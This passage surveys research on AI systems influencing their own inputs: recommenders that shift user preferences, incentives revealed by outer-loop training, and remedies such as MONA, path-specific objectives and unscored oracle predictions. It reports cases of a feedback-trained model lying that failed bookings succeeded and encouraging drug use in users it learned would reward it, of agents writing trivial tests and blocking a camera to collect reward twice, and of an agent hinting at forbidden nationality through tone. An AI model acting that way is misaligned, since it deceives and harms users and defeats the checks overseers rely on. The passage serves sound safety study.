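Something similar can happen with people. Suppose a news app correctly predicts 90 percent of clicks for half of its readers and 50 percent for the other half, for an average of 70 percent. If it shows stories that drive the second half away, its average accuracy rises to 90 percent, even though it doesn't predict any reader's clicks better than before.

### Present, revealed and pursued

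Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things people often confuse. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would raise the agent's score. It is *revealed* if the training method, given enough capacity and experience, would teach that behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the agent behaves that way.

The news app has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. Training that scores each prediction separately on a fixed log hides this incentive, but a method that compares how whole versions of the app perform over several months could reveal it. Even then, the app might not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which stories make people leave.

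A developer can therefore reveal an incentive by accident, without touching the score, just by switching to a different training method.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests in which an agent can improve its later scores by changing its own inputs, and passes if it doesn't. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers in each round and loses points equal to its squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both normally have a variance of 1. A program that predicts zero for both then loses an average of 2 points per round. If it instead always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second, it loses only about 1.25, because its average loss on the first number rises by 0.25 while its loss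 on the second falls from 1 to zero.

Ordinary gradient descent passed this test, because each update reduces the error in the current round and the trick's benefit comes a round later. The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss function didn't change, but with large populations the programs often learned the trick. A copy that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower losses later, so the outer loop kept and copied it.

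In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more right away but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Training is supposed to count only the immediate reward, so an agent passes by defecting. Cooperating fails the test because it stands for any short-term sacrifice that improves the agent's later inputs, such as showing readers stories that drive some of them away.

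Simple learners defected, while agents trained with the outer loop often cooperated, even when the outer loop compared rewards from a single round. An agent that habitually cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator.

Q-learning can fail without any outer loop, even when it is told to ignore the future. Here it keeps an average of the past rewards for each action. If the agent goes through periods of mostly cooperating and periods of mostly defecting, each action usually follows another of the same kind, and the averages make cooperating look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time, though only after the researchers had chosen a starting point that made this possible.

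Companies also run outer loops. If a company deploys 20 recommenders and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month, the company will favor any that changed users in ways that produce clicks, even if each one trained on a fixed log.

### Context swapping and a simulated recommender

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*. They ran many agents in separate copies of the same environment and moved every agent to a different copy after each step. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the next agent in that copy, so the cooperating agent gains no advantage when the outer loop compares agents. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. However, with ten agents and an outer-loop update after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

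It didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation, where a recommender learned to predict the clicks of ten types of users. Users grew more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. When population-based training selected the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster.

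More accurate recommenders might change users more however they were trained, so the researchers also compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Below about 60 percent accuracy, users changed less with the outer loop than with ordinary training, and above that level they changed more. This suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it is evidence about training methods rather than about real readers.

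Context swapping failed there because the copies started with the same users, but each group developed differently, so a recommender moved to a new copy had to serve users with different tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds. Swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first, but the drift ended up larger than it was without swapping. Moving between groups eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which strengthens their interest in those topics.

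### Language models trained on approval

A language model can earn approval by helping people or by telling them what they want to hear. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "have a good night" are common, so the prediction rewarded flattery. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, which favored long answers over asking what the user meant. The developers now use the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

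Flattery is easy to find in current chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model rated a chatbot's replies to people leaning toward one side of a decision. On average across 30 tasks, the replies were more flattering and more agreeable than neutral. This doesn't prove that training on approval causes the flattery, because a model could also learn it from human text. *Position* (2026) argues that approval does matter, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering.

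Experiments can test the cause directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded such replies. When only 2 percent of users rewarded them, it learned to recognize those users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

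The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75 percent of the training data, barely changed the harmful behavior, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than a lie about a ticket.

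The researchers simulated the users and chose situations where they expected manipulation to be rewarded. Real users may be harder to fool or may notice a missing ticket before they rate the conversation. But the result for the 2 percent is worrying even if most people give sensible ratings, because a test that averages over all users could miss what happens to the few who don't.

### Rewarding only the next step

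The simplest way to hide an incentive is to reward each action only for its immediate result, called *myopic* training. On its own, this tends to produce agents that can't plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an overseer's judgment of how useful each action is likely to be later. The agent can learn long plans, but only ones that look good to the overseer in advance.

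In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward if it passed the tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, because these made the second step easier. With MONA, the reward for passing no longer counted toward the test-writing step. The model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on independent tests.

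Another experiment used a grid world where an agent could cheat by blocking a camera and collecting a reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reanalyzed the original data and found that the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. But MONA's overseer in that experiment already knew the right behavior. When Heath replaced it with a learned model of approval, the best agent still didn't cheat, but it did the task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained this agent for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might close much of the gap, but it might also bring back the cheating.

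The overseer has to judge the plan, not its results. In a loan-review task, the agent had to summarize applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, even though nationality would have helped it predict the correct decision. When the overseer's approval depended on how well a frozen model decided after reading the summary, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

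A one-step objective doesn't protect against influence that earns reward within a single step. A flattering reply earns approval immediately, and the harmful chats in the user-feedback experiments lasted only one or two turns. The objective also doesn't help if an outer loop selects agents by their long-term results. Myopic training also sacrifices good plans that no overseer would have recognized. In early 2025, the MONA paper described such training as probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for far more capable agents.

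### Leaving chosen effects out of the score

In the 2022 paper that retested the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues take a more selective approach. They call part of a situation *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, like a person's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part followed a default course that the action can't change. The agent can respond to changes in the delicate part, but it gains nothing by causing them.

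In one example, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river. If the score is calculated as if the person stays put whatever the agent does, pushing gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path without helping them.

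In the recommender simulation, three versions of this objective reduced but didn't stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, because people came to like whatever they saw. Removing an incentive is enough only if the situation is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

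Replay can be seen as a crude form of the same idea, with the recorded inputs as the default course. A navigation app trained on recorded traffic has no incentive to jam road A, but it may jam the road anyway. A path-specific objective can be more precise. The trading policy could pay the higher prices its purchases cause, while its score values the million shares it already owns at a forecast of what the price would be without those purchases. This would give it a reason to keep its orders small without rewarding it for pushing the price up.

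Designing such a score requires a causal model of how prices would have moved without the trades. Experiments alone can't supply this model for effects over more than one step, so designers must rely on simulations or extra assumptions. They must also decide which effects are delicate, which is partly a moral question.

### Scoring predictions that nobody reads

Even a system that only makes predictions can gain from influencing the world. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if a forecaster publishes a risk of 5 percent, but a 99 percent chance if it publishes 99 percent, because depositors panic. Both forecasts match the resulting risk, but the expected squared error is 0.048 for the first and 0.010 for the second. A forecaster rewarded for low error therefore does better by publishing 99 percent, which almost certainly ruins the bank. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles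 Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of answers in such cases instead of letting the predictor pick one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the incentive by scoring only a small, random share of predictions and hiding those from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome of each hidden prediction and calculates its score. Predictions that people read aren't scored, so the predictor can't gain by influencing its readers.

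They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its predictions. But if a company would have earned 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8. For that company, a prediction of 10.5 would have come true, and a network scored on predictions that people read might have learned to give it.

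The safe prediction is therefore wrong whenever people's reactions matter. For road A, it would be 20 minutes, the travel time in the logs, no matter how many drivers followed the advice. It is more useful as a warning, when people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. The method also needs a real outcome for every unread prediction. To score a prediction about a new medical treatment, someone has to try the treatment without seeing the prediction. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the unread cases occur only in the system's planning model, which avoids withholding real answers but makes the result depend on that model.

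*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that can describe its own influence without gaining from it. It would train on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published predictions would never reward or penalize it. It could still treat publication as an intervention, as in the two-box problem, and predict what would happen if someone published a particular forecast. For the bank, it could report that each forecast would come true if published. Separate code, with rules that people can inspect, would then choose which one to publish.

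Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, and the other is the most that training could multiply that share. To illustrate with made-up figures, if the largest share were one in a million and training multiplied it at most a hundredfold, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, but the paper specifies requirements for such a system rather than a finished design.

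The proposal also rules out using errors after deployment to choose between saved versions of the predictor, because that would be an outer loop. Most companies would find this practice hard to give up, since they usually run trials to compare versions on live results.

### Modeling the influence and penalizing it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, take the opposite approach and make the influence explicit. Their method works as follows:

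1. Collect logs of the lists that users saw and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each user's current preferences from this history, so that the inferred preferences predict the next choice.
3. Let a new recommender show lists to the modeled users, and track how their preferences would move.
4. Choose some *safe shifts*, which are changes in preferences that seem acceptable. The researchers used two, no change at all and the change that would occur if people saw random recommendations.
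5. Train the recommender to show items that users would like under their current preferences and also under both sets of safe preferences.

The test used simulated users, whose true preferences were known. The table shows how well the items each recommender chose matched each set of preferences, summed over ten steps. "Long-term" recommenders maximized the total, while "short-term" ones maximized only the next step.

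| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender produced the most engagement by moving people toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. People ended up with items they would originally have slightly disliked. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The short-term recommender moved people in the same direction, though less far, so shortening the recommender's horizon was only a partial solution.

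These recommenders trained directly on the true simulated users, which would be like experimenting on real people. When the researchers instead trained recommenders on a user model learned from logs, the penalty still worked, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized recommender. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized total at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A new recommender can lead users into situations that are rare in the logs, where the model is least reliable.

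The simulation was also favorable to the method. The researchers had logs from a mixture of recommenders, assumed they knew how preferences turn into choices, and designed the users so that a recommender would gain from manipulating them. With real users, nobody can observe preferences directly to check the estimates.

Choosing the safe shifts is even harder. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of jazz was 0.2 when she joined a music service, would be 0.3 after random recommendations, and is now 0.9 because the service introduced her to musicians she loves. Her enjoyment of pop is 0.6 in all three cases. Adding the three values with equal weights gives jazz 1.4 and pop 1.8, so the service goes back to playing pop. Likewise, if someone joined a video site while addicted to gambling, the penalty would favor the gambling videos she used to like. Carroll and colleagues call their safe shifts crude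 and cautious, and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed.

### When to hide influence and when to measure it

Carroll and colleagues argue that a company can't avoid this problem by keeping a recommender's influence out of its training, because choosing any recommender means choosing how to influence users. Their results with a short-term recommender support this, as does the drift under random recommendations in the earlier simulation. Two years earlier, Krueger and colleagues had given a reason to hide the incentive to change people's preferences rather than penalize change. They distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, and often prefer the first because people should be free to change their minds after hearing good arguments.

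Which approach is better depends a lot on whether people can measure the effect and agree on what counts as worse. Delays on road A are measurable in minutes and market impact in dollars, and more of either is plainly worse, so it makes sense to model these effects and penalize the agent for them. People don't agree on how much a person's politics or taste in music should change, so it seems safer to leave any gain from changing them out of the agent's score.

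The company should still measure those changes, because they can happen without any incentive. But if it tests many recommenders and always deploys the one with the most clicks among those that pass a test for preference shifts, it creates another outer loop. Over time, this will favor recommenders that change people in ways the test doesn't detect, much as the booking assistant stopped lying and began to discourage bookings. Keeping at least one measure, such as a yearly survey of users, out of the deployment decision would help.
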